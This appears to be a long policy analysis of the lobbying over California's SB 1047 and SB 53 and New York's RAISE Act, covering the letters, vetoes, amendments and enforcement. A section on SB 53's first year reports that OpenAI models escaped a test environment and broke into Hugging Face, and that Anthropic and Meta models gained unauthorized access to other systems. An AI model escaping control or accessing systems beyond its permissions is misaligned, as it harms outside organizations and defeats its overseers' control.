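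Kwon made the patchwork argument in one sentence, saying that federal policies, "rather than a patchwork of state laws", would foster innovation and help the United States lead on global standards. He cited no conflict between SB 1047 and another state's law. He also accepted that states could legislate on bias in hiring and on deepfakes, though fifty different laws on those subjects would be just as much of a patchwork. The argument therefore cannot explain by itself why frontier models need a single federal rule, and it depends on the claim about national security. It was partly right as a forecast, since New York and Illinois also had frontier AI laws by 2026, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*.

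The letter then turned to the economy. Kwon predicted that SB 1047 would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California.

He cited President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and "a series of bills to regulate frontier AI models", three of which OpenAI had endorsed, as evidence that the federal government was already acting. He said the Future of AI Innovation Act would give Congress's backing to the AI Safety Institute, the CREATE AI Act would widen access to research resources, and the National Science Foundation AI Education Act would train workers. He did not describe any of the three as requiring developers to test models, write safety plans or report incidents.

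Kwon also wrote that OpenAI had "signed on to" the executive order, which he said included voluntary commitments. Companies had made those commitments in July 2023, three months before the order, as Kwon correctly implied earlier in the letter. The error makes federal policy sound more settled than it was. The commitments were not binding, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Finally, Kwon compared AI to the telephone and the internet, which he said the federal government mainly regulates. The internet fits this claim poorly, because California had passed its own data privacy and net neutrality laws when Congress did not act.

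### Wiener's same-day reply

In his office's press release, *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), Wiener said, "What's notable about the OpenAI letter is that it doesn't criticize a single provision". He was "extremely appreciative" that OpenAI appeared to acknowledge that two core provisions were "reasonable and implementable": a safety evaluation before the release of a very powerful model, and the ability to shut down such a model while the developer still possessed it. He added that OpenAI had repeatedly promised to do the evaluations.

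Wiener agreed that Congress would ideally handle the issue, but it had not done so and he doubted that it would. He said that by OpenAI's reasoning, California would never have passed its privacy law, and Californians would have no protection for their data. He had told Lofgren more bluntly that, apart from banning TikTok, Congress had passed no major technology law "since computers used floppy disks to share data". Kwon did not say in his letter who should set binding rules while Congress deliberated.

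Wiener replied that testing models for catastrophic capabilities could only help national security. He cited endorsements from Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who had directed the Pentagon's AI center, and Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense for nuclear, chemical and biological defense programs. The endorsements are good evidence that the bill did not endanger national security, but Kwon's main claim was that federal agencies would do the job better. Shanahan's statement is relevant to that claim because he praised the bill for picking up where the executive order had left off and addressing the most dangerous near-term risks "at the state level".

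### Did OpenAI accept testing and shutdown?

Wiener was almost correct that Kwon had not criticized a single provision. Kwon did mention the safety protocols, the Attorney General and the Board of Frontier Models, but he disputed who should administer the duties, not what they required. He did not say whether OpenAI thought 72 hours was too short for an incident report or a yearly audit too expensive.

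That is far from showing that OpenAI accepted the bill's requirements. Kwon gave only "some" of OpenAI's concerns and supported the intent behind only "some" of the provisions. OpenAI may have raised other objections during its months of talks with Wiener's staff. Kwon also predicted that the bill would slow innovation, which is a complaint about its effects even though he did not trace the slowdown to a clause. If the bill's duties would slow developers, a federal law with the same duties would too.

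Wiener also had little reason to infer that OpenAI found the shutdown requirement reasonable. Kwon wrote that OpenAI shared the concerns Lofgren had expressed in a letter to Wiener on August 7. Lofgren (2024), the senior Democrat on the House science committee, had criticized several provisions, including the shutdown requirement. She argued that "kill switches" would destroy the businesses that grow up around AI models, since no entrepreneur would build a product on a system that its developer could turn off at any time. Wiener had answered that the duty covered only models in the developer's possession. Kwon quoted only Lofgren's warnings about the economy, so he may not have meant to adopt her other criticisms, but he did not set aside her complaint about shutdown.

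On testing, Wiener had better evidence than OpenAI's silence, because Kwon wrote that the White House commitments, which included testing before release, "reinforced our existing practices". OpenAI had also made the Seoul commitments, which were closer to SB 1047's safety protocol. Kwon didn't mention those, but he did mention the Seoul Declaration, a separate statement by governments at the same summit.

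Wiener reminded Lofgren that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told a Senate committee in May 2023 that the government should license the most advanced models. That recommendation was stricter than SB 1047, which required no license or advance approval.

Given this record, OpenAI could not credibly have called the testing duty impossible, but it had not promised to accept a legal duty enforced by California, which is what Kwon wrote to oppose. Wiener's claim about testing rests on existing practice. He cited earlier promises only for the evaluations, and neither the White House nor the Seoul promises included an ability to shut models down, so his claim about shutdown rests only on OpenAI's silence about it.

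### The best case for OpenAI

A company that thinks California is the wrong authority to regulate AI has no reason to suggest changes to California's bill. If Kwon had asked for a longer reporting deadline, he would have implied that the bill was acceptable with that change. Wiener could then have granted the request and announced that he had met OpenAI's concerns, as he did with Anthropic.

An objection to a state setting the rules can also be complete without any claim that the rules are bad. Someone might think that every frontier developer should test for biological weapons risk and still want one federal agency to design the tests, because that agency can see classified information and negotiate with other governments. That person would object equally to a well-drafted state bill and a poorly drafted one. On this reading, Kwon was consistent in not discussing the bill's clauses, and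 Wiener was mistaken to treat the omission as a gap in Kwon's argument.

The weight of the objection depends on the federal alternative. Kwon asked California to give up a bill with enforceable duties and pointed instead to federal bills that, as he described them, had none. If OpenAI wanted the same duties in federal law, it could have endorsed a federal bill that contained them or offered to help write one. Altman's testimony suggests that the company might once have done so. Wiener could have tested this by asking whether OpenAI would support the text of SB 1047 as an act of Congress. OpenAI would have either made a real concession by agreeing or shown by refusing that it objected to more than state legislation.

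### Would companies leave?

Kwon repeated Lofgren's warning of a "real risk" that companies would "incorporate in other jurisdictions or simply not release models in California", and added his own prediction about engineers and entrepreneurs.

Wiener called this a "tired argument" and repeated two of his earlier replies: the same fear about California's privacy law had never come true, and SB 1047 would apply to any company doing business in the state, wherever it was located. The second reply is a strong answer to the threat to relocate. The bill's text left its scope unclear, but if Wiener was right, a developer could avoid the law only by giving up all business in California, which he called the fifth largest economy in the world.

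That does not answer the other half of Lofgren's sentence, about companies withholding models. Her example was Meta, which had recently decided not to release an advanced multimodal model (one that handles images and other media as well as text) in Europe, a decision she blamed on European rules. Meta did not have to relocate to withhold the model, and Europe is a much larger market than California. The example shows that a warning about withheld models is not always a bluff, though it cannot show what Meta would have done in California, because SB 1047 differed from the European rules.

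The privacy law is a useful precedent on relocation because it also applied to companies based elsewhere. It is little help in predicting whether companies would withhold models, since it did not require them to judge whether a product might help cause a catastrophe before releasing it. The opponents' evidence was no better. NVCA's *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024) opened its case by citing the more than 4,200 California AI startups that had raised money since 2020, which shows how much the state could lose but not how likely that loss was.

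A more direct test came in 2025, when California enacted SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report the most serious incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic kept their headquarters in San Francisco, and OpenAI has continued to release frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra in 2026. State regulation of frontier AI has not, by itself, caused an exodus, but SB 53 demanded less than SB 1047, so nobody can say whether the stricter bill would have driven companies or models away.

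### The letters from Congress

Kwon cited members of Congress as allies. On August 15, eight California Democrats in the House, including Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, had asked Newsom to veto the bill if it passed. They called it "somewhat unusual" for sitting members to comment on state legislation, GovTech reported. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, issued a statement the next day calling the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed" (Brice, 2024, *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger*, Fortune).

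Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote again on August 19, this time to the Speaker of the Assembly, after reading the amendments. They welcomed the new public reporting requirements and said they would support the whistleblower protections. But they still thought the science of AI safety was too immature for such a restrictive law. They also feared the bill would discourage open models and strengthen the largest companies, which would be well placed to influence the regulators.

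Lofgren and Eshoo made a better argument for federal action than Kwon did. If California restricted the release of an open model, they wrote, someone could publish it in another state and Californians could download it from the internet. They preferred federal controls on the physical tools needed to make a weapon. Wiener could reply that the bill would apply to any developer doing business in California, but it would not reach developers with no business there. Lofgren and Eshoo also acknowledged that their position was an exception. They had defended California's privacy laws and its special powers under the Clean Air Act against federal preemption, but they thought the federal interest was greater here.

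The bill's opponents disagreed about how serious the danger was. Lofgren saw "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties, and NetChoice and its co-signers told Newsom that the harms were "entirely theoretical". Kwon wanted the National Security Council to manage the same risks. Wiener pointed out to Lofgren that OpenAI itself had identified these capabilities as a potential threat in its 2023 report on GPT-4. Legislators had good reason to want a federal law soon if they believed Kwon, but no reason to want one if they believed NetChoice.

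### The final votes

The Assembly passed SB 1047 on August 28 by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day by 30 to 9, according to the Legislature's official record. Press releases from Senator Scott Wiener's office gave slightly different totals. *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* put the first vote at 49–15, and *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor* put the second at 29–9. California legislators can add or change votes after a roll call if the result stays the same, which probably explains the difference.

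LegiScan's *Votes* shows that the Senate passed an earlier version of the bill 32–1 in May. Eight more senators voted no in August, even though the amendments had mostly weakened it. The bill's 48 votes in the Assembly were six short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly that the bill selected models by their cost and computing power instead of by the risks they posed. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it did not account for whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

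He then rejected much of what the industry had told him. He wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting and that "safety protocols must be adopted". He disagreed with those who saw no problem to solve, and with those who thought California had no role in regulating AI's potential effects on national security. He said a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act, but that it had to be based on evidence and science.

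| Argument against SB 1047 | Who made it | Newsom's position |
|---|---|---|
| The federal government should regulate these risks | OpenAI, CalChamber, Lofgren and Eshoo | Rejected |
| The harms are theoretical | NetChoice | Rejected, though he asked for more evidence |
| The science is not ready | Lofgren, Meta | Largely accepted |
| Companies and talent will leave | OpenAI, Lofgren | Not mentioned, though he feared for innovation |
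| Developers would answer for other people's misuse | Meta, Y Combinator, CalChamber | Not mentioned |
| The bill overlooks dangerous smaller models | Newsom himself | His main reason |

Newsom vetoed the bill, as OpenAI wanted, but he dismissed OpenAI's central argument. His position was much closer to Lofgren's. She had written that she supported rules to "guard against demonstrable risks to public safety", and he used the same words in his message to describe the AI Safety Institute's work. The match suggests that someone in his office had read her letter closely, but it doesn't show how much the letter influenced his decision.

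Newsom's own main reason for the veto is open to serious criticism. If small models can also be dangerous, the state could add a rule for them and keep the one for large models. The veto left both without one. In complaining about basic functions, he also overlooks that the same general-purpose model that drafts emails for one user might help another design a pathogen. The setting in which a company deploys the model therefore reveals little about this danger. His approach suits a system that screens job applicants or sets bail, where the harm comes from the use the deployer has chosen.

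Wiener summed up Newsom's veto message as an argument that the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a statement from his office, he called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd". He also said he would have welcomed the criticism while there was still time to change the text. Newsom generally does not comment on pending bills, according to GovTech, so a sponsor may learn of a fatal objection only when it is too late to address it.

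Lofgren praised the veto and repeated that the issue belonged at the federal level. She said in the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024) that Congress and the administration were "both moving on AI governance". Without waiting for federal action, Newsom convened a group of AI experts to advise the state, and Wiener used their recommendations to write SB 53 the following year.

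## California SB 53: opposition to a disclosure law

The expert group that Newsom convened after the veto published its final report in June 2025. Three weeks later, Wiener used its recommendations to expand SB 53, a smaller bill that had dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. The amendments, which his office announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, would also require the largest AI companies to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks.

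The Assembly passed SB 53 by 57 votes to 7 on September 12, and the Senate agreed the next day by 29 to 8, the San Francisco Public Press reported. Newsom signed it on September 29, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Several large developers already did much of what SB 53 required, so the fight over it shows which objections remain when a bill requires few changes in practice.

### What the law requires

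SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, the same computing threshold as SB 1047. Its main duties fall on those that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Such a developer must publish a safety framework describing how it sets risk thresholds, tests its models against them, uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased weights and handles risks from models used internally. The developer decides what goes into the framework but must then follow it.

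A large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a new model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of risks from internal use. All developers above the computing threshold must report "critical safety incidents" to the same office within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million in penalties per violation.

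SB 1047 would have imposed a duty of reasonable care, banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, and required a shutdown capability, yearly audits and customer checks by cloud providers. SB 53 contains none of these provisions. In July 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) added a requirement that developers disclose whether they could shut down their models, but the committee's September summary of the bill no longer lists it.

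### What the working group contributed

Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, led Newsom's group. Its report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Developers know the most about their own models, the report argued, so the state should make them disclose what they know and let others check it.

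Much of SB 53 follows the report closely. The report compared AI developers' private knowledge with that of tobacco companies, which had concealed that smoking causes lung cancer, and the bill required developers to publish their risk assessments. The report favored combining mandatory incident reports from developers with voluntary ones from the public, and the bill set up both. The report also pointed out that a company could release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law, so ordinary whistleblower rules might not protect an employee who reported it.

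The working group's report had called third-party risk assessment "essential", but Wiener's July 8 text did not require audits. The Assembly committee added an audit requirement, starting in 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow, but the bill no longer included it by September.

The legislature also departed from the report on scope by adding a revenue test. The group had cautioned against using a developer's size to decide who is covered, because small companies can build risky models too, and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. CalChamber quoted this warning back to Wiener. The parts of its letter that the committee reprinted do not mention the group's support for outside assessment.

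### What changed between July and September

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in September that the bill had become narrower "to address opposition concerns". The table compares the July text, including the committee's amendments, with the text that passed. The last column is based on the letters reprinted in the committee's two analyses.

| Subject | July 2025 | September 2025 | Who had asked |
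|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue threshold | $100 million | $500 million | The committee took $100 million from an Anthropic proposal; no letter asks for $500 million |
| Maximum fine | $10 million | $1 million | CalChamber wanted gentler enforcement, but had named no figure |
| Contractors who blow the whistle | Protects them | Leaves them out | CalChamber objected to calling them employees, but suggested protecting them under another name |
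| Assessments of internal-use risks | Developer publishes them | State receives confidential summaries | CalChamber wanted less detailed disclosure in general |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2030 | None | No letter mentions them |
| Power to change who is covered | Attorney General | Legislature, advised by the Department of Technology | CalChamber |
| Report on each new model | Separate document | Existing system card is enough | CalChamber |
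| Loss of control over a model | Reportable if it causes death, injury or property damage | Reportable only for death or injury | CalChamber wanted to "eliminate vague triggers" |

Lowering the maximum fine from $10 million affected only repeat violations in which a developer knowingly broke the law and created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe. For a first violation of that kind, the July maximum was already $1 million.

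The September text was harsher on minor violations. Under the July text, an unknowing violation that endangered nobody carried a fine of at most $10,000, and a first offender who fixed the problem within 30 days paid nothing. The September text replaced July's tiered fines with a single maximum of $1 million, with the amount depending on severity. CalChamber then complained about a "$1 million fine for a possible paperwork error" and about having no chance to correct mistakes. A court would be unlikely to impose the maximum for a late document, but the complaint had merit, and Wiener could have addressed it by restoring the lowest tier.

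The September text removed contractors altogether, which went further than CalChamber had asked. The July text had defined "employee" to include freelancers, contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on catastrophic risk. CalChamber feared that this would blur the legal line between employees and contractors, and proposed the term "covered person" for both. The committee noted that removing contractors would end protection for auditors and outside red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses. Anthropic had asked Wiener to leave contractors out of SB 1047's whistleblower section in 2024, but did not make the same request in its 2025 letter.

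CalChamber wanted a test based on a model's risk, and the higher revenue threshold moved the bill away from that. In its July letter, CalChamber argued that a test based on size made the bill both too broad and too narrow. The committee had added the first revenue threshold to spare small startups, a concern Chamber of Progress shared.

CalChamber objected to disclosure mainly on security grounds. It compared publishing cybersecurity practices in detail to a bank posting a plan of its cameras and guard routines online. It did not single out the assessments of internal use. When those assessments became confidential, CalChamber objected that sending them every three months was unnecessary and that the state would need "ironclad safeguards" against theft. The security concern is reasonable for any office that collects such documents. The quarterly deadline was less of a problem, because a developer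 could choose another reasonable schedule.

### Who supported and opposed the bill

Anthropic was not on the committee's list of supporters in July but was on it in September, after the bill had become narrower. SB 53 resembled the company's 2024 proposal to enforce honesty and transparency before any harm occurred and to let developers set safety standards. In its letter, Anthropic argued that without a law, competition could push developers to "dial back their own safety and disclosure programs". The endorsement also served Anthropic's commercial interest, since it already published safety disclosures of this kind.

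Groups that opposed the bill outright in September included Chamber of Progress, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Consumer Technology Association. Chamber of Progress had written in July that the bill required detailed plans for "every conceivable misuse scenario" and burdened startups. The July text required developers to describe how they assessed catastrophic risks but did not specify which scenarios to plan for. It applied only to developers that had used very large amounts of computing power. Chamber of Progress also criticized a $100 million threshold for computing costs, which was not in the July 8 text.

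CalChamber, CCIA, TechNet and the Insights Association opposed SB 53 unless it was amended. Google, Meta and OpenAI appear on neither the committee's list of supporters nor its list of opponents, and Google registered no position of its own. Meta called the bill a positive step toward balanced regulation after Newsom had signed it, when saying so committed the company to little.

Albergotti (2025) reported in *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* that AI companies opposed SB 53 as the first step down a slippery slope. This is an objection to the whole bill, since no wording in SB 53 could stop a later legislature from passing a stricter law. Companies may prefer not to put this objection in a letter, because it implies that the bill itself is tolerable.

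### OpenAI's letter to Newsom

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote to Newsom on August 11, 2025, while SB 53 was before the Assembly. His letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), did not name the bill. He asked California to treat developers as complying with state rules if they signed "a parallel regulatory framework" or made a safety agreement with a federal agency, an approach called deemed compliance. OpenAI would have qualified both ways. It had just announced that it would sign the European Union's Code of Practice, which sets out how developers can meet the EU's AI law, and it had agreed to let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test its models.

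Lehane wrote that the European code "already creates requirements similar to many being contemplated in California", which made it hard for OpenAI to argue that such requirements were unworkable. His best argument was that proving the same thing to two governments does not make a company any safer.

But the proposal would have removed more than duplicate paperwork. Under Lehane's wording, a developer that signed the code would qualify whether or not it followed the code. The agreement with CAISI covered tests of capabilities related to national security, which cannot replace a published framework or protection for whistleblowers. Under the European code, developers send their safety documents to an EU office and must publish summaries only where needed to manage risk, so a company could have satisfied a California disclosure law while disclosing little to the public.

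In *The Safe Harbor Trap*, a blogger writing as nomadsvagabonds called the request "regulatory arbitrage", meaning that OpenAI was looking for the easiest rules. The letter does not prove that OpenAI had this motive, but a company that did could have used the proposal that way.

The final bill added a deemed-compliance clause that was not in the July text and was stricter than OpenAI had proposed. It covered only federal rules that the Office of Emergency Services had designated as at least as strict as SB 53, so following the European code or a company's own agreement with an agency did not count. OpenAI's letter may have prompted the clause, though CalChamber had also suggested in July that the bill should anticipate national or international benchmarks.

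Lehane also warned against creating a "California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) for AI innovation". CEQA, a 1970 law, requires public agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it, and opponents can delay construction by challenging the study in court. OpenAI (2025) explained the comparison in a post the next day, saying that CEQA had made housing much harder to build because people had not understood its broader effects.

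The comparison is weak because SB 53 lacks the features that make CEQA slow. Under SB 53, a developer needs no approval to release a model, and only the Attorney General can seek fines over the developer's framework and reports. It works better as a warning that a modest law can grow through court rulings and amendments, but that warning would apply to almost any statute.

Lehane's remaining points did not conflict with the bill either. He said states could not run tests that require sensitive information and national security expertise, but SB 53 did not require the state to run any tests. He also asked California to spare small developers, and SB 53 applied its main requirements only to large ones.

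### Did a milder bill draw milder objections?

CalChamber's objections became more specific. In 2024 it said no amount of clarification could fix SB 1047, but in July 2025 it told Wiener that "we anticipate that amendments can be made to address these issues" and listed many of them. OpenAI also changed its position. It first asked California to leave frontier safety to the federal government, and later asked for a different way to comply with state rules.

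SB 53 followed the advice of Governor Newsom's own expert working group. This probably gave groups that wanted his support a reason, beyond the bill's content, to argue about details. CalChamber repeatedly presented its requests as ways to bring the bill closer to the working group's report.

Concessions did not always narrow the dispute. In July, CalChamber wanted safeguards against abuse of the whistleblower section and a different term for contractors. By September, the section excluded contractors and covered only employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents. Although the section was now weaker, CalChamber objected to all of it, arguing that existing law made it unnecessary.

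The argument from existing law was partly right. California already protected employees who reported violations of the law, and SB 53 made it a violation for a large developer to ignore its own framework. The older law should therefore protect an engineer outside the safety team who reported such a violation. It would not protect an employee who reported a grave danger when no law had been broken, which was the gap the working group had identified.

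### The subpoenas

The advocacy group Encode co-sponsored SB 53. In October 2025 its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, wrote on X that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home that August with a subpoena from OpenAI. Calvin, who had worked on SB 1047 for another sponsor, said the subpoena demanded his private messages with California legislators and former OpenAI employees. He accused the company of using a lawsuit to intimidate its critics. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that also supported the bill, said OpenAI had subpoenaed him too.

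OpenAI issued the subpoenas in its lawsuit with Elon Musk, who was trying to stop the company from changing its corporate structure. Jason Kwon replied that Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding such groups. He added that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only commented on how to harmonize it with other standards.

The brief gives OpenAI a plausible reason to ask Encode about its funding and its contacts with Musk. It does not explain well why OpenAI sought messages with legislators about a safety bill, which had little to do with whether OpenAI could restructure. Even if OpenAI did not intend to intimidate anyone, a small group has less time to work on a bill when it must answer a large company's lawyers in the last weeks of a legislative session, though SB 53 still passed.

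### The first year in force

The law took effect on January 1, 2026. Anthropic had published a compliance framework the month before. The Office of Emergency Services opened a reporting portal, and its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page explains that the state wanted mandatory reports because, although the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail.

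The first prominent accusation of a breach came within six weeks. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI had treated the model as a high cybersecurity risk, but said that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act independently for long periods. Johnston told Fortune (2026) that the alleged violation was "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The Attorney General's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

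Johnston could make the accusation because OpenAI had published a framework, and departing from it was now potentially illegal. But the law lets developers write their own rules, and they can write them loosely. The legislature dropped an audit requirement under which auditors would have had to identify any part of a framework too unclear for them to judge whether the company had complied.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation had raised a similar concern before the law took effect. Its paper *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argued that the state had no systematic way to verify compliance and would have to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. It also quoted Newsom's own verdict that the law "does a little, not enough".

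#### Incidents that nobody had to report

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Mission Local, which published the article, reported that the law also did not cover later disclosures that models at Anthropic and Meta had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems.

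KQED gave two reasons: the law covers only incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The first reason matters more because, in the September 2025 text, the exclusion for evaluations applies only to incidents in which a model deceives its developer to escape its controls. A loss of control that injured someone would be reportable even if it began during a test.

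The July 2025 text might have covered the break-in, because it included losses of control that damaged tangible or intangible property, but the state would still have had to show that Hugging Face suffered such damage. SB 1047 provided a more direct basis for requiring a report, because it covered incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. These included a model acting on its own in ways its user had not requested.

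Wiener said that Newsom should have kept the original bill. Newsom's spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, told Mission Local that "SB 53 was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The law requires the Department of Technology to recommend changes each year to the definitions of frontier models and developers, but not to the definition of an incident, so the legislature would have to fix that definition itself.

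#### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

On August 21, 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted the law to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*) and to cover models still in training (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). In September it endorsed four more California bills. Nair reported in Forkast, a news site, that SB 813 concerned independent risk assessments and AB 1405 set standards for AI auditors.

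A year earlier, Lehane had warned Newsom about a CEQA for AI. If eight months under SB 53 had seriously slowed OpenAI's work, the company would have been unlikely to ask for more of it. This is indirect evidence of the law's burden, and OpenAI had thousands of employees and an urgent need to repair its reputation. California went on to sue OpenAI over the break-in that November. The request is weak evidence of how much the law burdens a developer just above the $500 million threshold.

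Other predictions also held up poorly. Chamber of Progress had warned that uncertainty about liability could push AI development out of California or abroad, but the leading developers stayed. CalChamber had worried that reporting duties would be infeasible and their triggers too vague. In the first serious test, the final triggers were clear, but the state concluded that they did not cover a widely publicized break-in.

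#### Did Wiener give up too much?

On the day Newsom signed the bill, Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that industry lobbying had weakened it and that developers would not have to report hacking that hurt nobody. In December, Winshell (2025) argued in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had left too few people eligible for whistleblower protection.

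The criticism is strongest on incident reports. The narrower definition spared developers a few pages of paperwork but deprived the state of early warning of the events it most needed to know about. Dropping the audit requirement has done little harm so far, because the July text would not have required any audits until 2030, but it left companies and auditors without a date to prepare for.

Wiener's gains from the concessions are harder to measure. The concessions did not win over CalChamber, TechNet or CCIA, which in September still opposed the bill unless it was amended. They may have helped secure Anthropic's support and Newsom's signature, though the committee's analyses do not show that either depended on a particular cut to the bill. Without the signature, Johnston would have had no framework to cite against OpenAI, and the company would have had no statute to ask California to strengthen.

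*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) took a similar view, calling the law a "critical first step". It recommended that California build its capacity for independent evaluation and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Several contributors had first-hand knowledge of the subject and have since joined organizations with a stake in it: Cuéllar now works at Anthropic, one adviser is at OpenAI, and another contributor has moved to the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports.

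Starting January 1, 2027, that office must send the legislature a yearly summary of incidents. Johnson (2025) reported for CalMatters that the summary will be anonymized, so the public will not learn which companies' models were involved.

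## New York's RAISE Act: changes made after the legislature had voted

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on June 12, 2025, three months before California passed SB 53, a less strict bill. Assembly member Alex Bores and state Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the New York bill. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, but only after legislative leaders agreed to replace nearly all of it with text modeled on California's. The industry therefore had two chances to change the bill, before the legislature voted and during the six months before Hochul decided.

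### What the legislature passed

The June text of the RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025) covered developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing power to train frontier models. It required them to publish a safety framework, keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, put safeguards in place before releasing a model, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The Attorney General could seek court orders and fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

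The strictest clause prohibited a developer from releasing a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused either by a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or by a model that, with no meaningful human intervention, did something that would be a crime if a person did it. SB 1047 had contained a similar ban, but SB 53 did not.

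Bores said he wrote the bill because companies had not lived up to the spirit of their 2023 White House promises, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. He said they were skipping safety checks and releasing models without public safety documents.

### Did the bill require audits?

Published accounts disagree about this. eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* listed third-party audits among the duties the legislature had approved. In December, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) also described a yearly independent audit.

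The RAISE Act's sponsors dropped its audit requirement before the legislature voted, so Hochul did not remove it. New York adds a letter to a bill's number each time a sponsor amends it, and the legislature voted on print B. The New York State Senate's published text of print A, the earlier version, required every large developer to hire an outside auditor each year and publish the auditor's report with redactions. Neither print B nor the law as later amended requires an audit, although a developer's framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess risks. Accounts that say Hochul removed the requirement probably relied on an older print.

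Print B also left out print A's protection for whistleblowers and its clause voiding contracts that shifted a developer's liability to its customers. It narrowed a developer's responsibility for other people's misuse as well. Under print A, a developer was responsible if it had made the harm "substantially easier or more likely". Print B required that the developer's activities be a substantial factor in the harm, that the misuse be foreseeable as a probable consequence, and that better design, security or safety protocols could have prevented it.

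### What the critics wrote

The R Street Institute's *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025) is a joint letter to legislative leaders, signed on May 12 by eight organizations, including Chamber of Progress, CCIA and NetChoice. The groups made a provision objection to the audit, citing it by section number. They also called the bill premature and wanted the state to regulate particular misuses of AI instead of models, and no amendment could have satisfied those objections. Some of their claims about the bill do not match print A or print B. They warned that developers might need "affirmative approval" before a release, which neither version required, and that fines would rise with a company's spending on computing power, although both versions set flat maximums for breaches of the safety duties. The groups may have been reading the bill as first introduced.

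A more useful objection came from about 30 investors, including Fred Wilson of Union Square Ventures and Ron Conway of SV Angel. Their letter of May 29, in Empire Report's *New York Investors Raise Concerns with AI Legislation* (2025), argued that few qualified AI auditors existed, so a yearly audit would delay releases and give an unproven industry power over product design. The sponsors removed the audits, apparently within two weeks of the letter, and the timing suggests but does not prove a connection. They could have postponed the audits instead, as a California committee did that July when it chose 2030 for SB 53.

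The investors' other main claim was that the bill would make it hard or impossible for individuals and small teams to release open-source models. This claim was weaker because the bill applied to developers that had spent $100 million training frontier models, and few small teams have spent that much.

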